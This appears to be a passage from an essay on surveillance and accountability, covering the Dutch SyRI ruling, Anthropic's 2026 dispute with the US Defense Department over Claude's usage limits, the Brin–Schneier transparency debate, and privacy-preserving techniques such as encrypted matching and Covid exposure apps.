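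Courts can do more when they rule on a whole system. The Dutch government's SyRI program combined records on tax, work, housing and benefits to flag people who might commit fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped it because the public could not check how it worked and the law did not adequately protect people's privacy. The government lost a tool that might have found fraud, but the ruling protected everyone in the files, including people who never knew the program had flagged them.

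People can appeal only against decisions they know about. Telling a suspect that he is on a list lets him correct a mistake, but it also warns him if the suspicion is right. Independent inspectors avoid this problem by reading secret files on the public's behalf, as New Zealand's inspector does. But they are useful only while the government tolerates them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general and three members of the board that reviews American counterterrorism surveillance, leaving the board with too few members to function fully.

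### When a supplier refuses

A company that makes an AI system can also refuse to let a government use it for surveillance. Anthropic tried this with the US Defense Department.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

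The department insisted that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Its spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was already illegal, according to WFMD. If so, the surveillance limit would have barely restricted the department. But the two sides may have meant different things by surveillance, since it may well be lawful to buy Americans' location data and have a model search it. In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups described how much data the department and other agencies already collect (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

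Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal label on 3 March. The next day, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

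OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and that OpenAI would keep running its own safeguards. A few days later, after criticism, it announced extra wording against deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right without seeing how the department uses the models.

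The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is evidence of bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
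| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld, two votes to one |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court accepted the department's fear that Claude might cause deaths by refusing to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent too. Lin's injunction still stands, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that one win was enough for the government to create risks for contractors who use Claude.

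On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

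The case shows how little control a supplier has over a model after handing it over. Lin found that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic's limits on the model's use existed only in a contract. If an official had used Claude to search Americans' messages, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told the company.

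A supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests before handing it over. But Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the court held that Claude's training could constrain military operations and therefore counted as a risk. Such training is the one limit a supplier can build into the model itself, and under this ruling it may also give the government grounds to exclude the supplier.

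The department could also turn to other companies, as Hegseth reminded Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that cites CNBC, reports that the department kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

Refusal also has drawbacks for the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Michael said that Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time whenever it wanted an exception, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control beyond its usage terms. Voters also can't remove a company's executives. But the department could still buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

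Anthropic said it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but investors still valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A smaller company might have given in. Anthropic's refusal made the government defend its position in court and may have helped push OpenAI to tighten its own contract. That is a modest achievement, but the public seldom gets to debate military uses of AI before they begin.

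### Watching the watchers

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin argued that nobody could stop cameras from spreading, so citizens should insist on watching the powerful in return. He imagined two cities full of cameras, one where only the police see the pictures and another where anyone can look through the cameras, including those inside police headquarters.

Schneier argued in *The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'* (2008) that equal disclosure does not remove differences in power. If a police officer demands your identity card, he can use your name to search his databases or arrest you. You gain very little by seeing his card in return.

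Suppose a tax official and a shopkeeper each discover that the other has cheated. The official can order an audit that costs the shopkeeper $10,000. The shopkeeper can complain, but if the complaint has only a 1% chance of costing the official the same amount, the official's expected loss is $100. An honest anti-corruption office that raised the chance to 50% would increase that expected loss to $5,000, even though the shopkeeper would know nothing more than before.

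This is why filming the police sometimes works. In May 2020 Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". A teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. The Yangs could film the masked men who seize them, but no court near them seems likely to act on the video. Even in a democracy the average effect may be small. An experiment in Washington, D.C. randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 officers and found no significant effect on their use of force or on complaints, although the police held the footage in that case.

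Brin replied to Schneier that free societies already depend on citizens holding the powerful to account. Schneier also wants open government, so they disagree mainly about how much privacy ordinary people should give up. The shopkeeper example supports Schneier on this point, because making the official's conduct public helps citizens even if their own lives stay private. Such openness can still do harm, for example by exposing an informer or an officer's home address.

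### Getting an answer without seeing the data

A sniffer dog can tell the police that a suitcase contains explosives without showing them what else is inside. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for arrangements like this, which let someone learn a particular fact without getting the rest of the data.

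Cryptography can also limit what a watcher learns from records. In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed a series of rural banks in the American West. It obtained the numbers of phones that had been near four of the banks, more than 150,000 in all, and found one that had been near three of them. The method worked, but it left the FBI with records on a great many innocent people. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to make this kind of comparison on encrypted lists. Several independent agencies each add a layer of encryption, which hides the numbers but still lets a computer find matches. The agencies then decrypt only the matches, which none of them can do alone.

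The Covid app in England and Wales warned people that they might have been exposed without revealing to the government who had met whom. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and when somebody tested positive, each phone checked its own record for that person's codes. Researchers estimated that the app prevented about a million infections in its first year. However, officials could not use it to trace an outbreak from person to person.

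Singapore's app could give officials more information, which ministers promised to use only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then restricted police access to investigations of serious crimes. Keeping data from a government protects people more reliably than a promise about how the data will be used, because the government can't give the police data it never received.

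Structured transparency still depends on who chooses the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among a million, so someone has to limit how many questions the police ask. Someone also has to check what they are searching for, because a system that can find a bank robber's phone without revealing anyone else's can find a protest organiser's phone in the same way.
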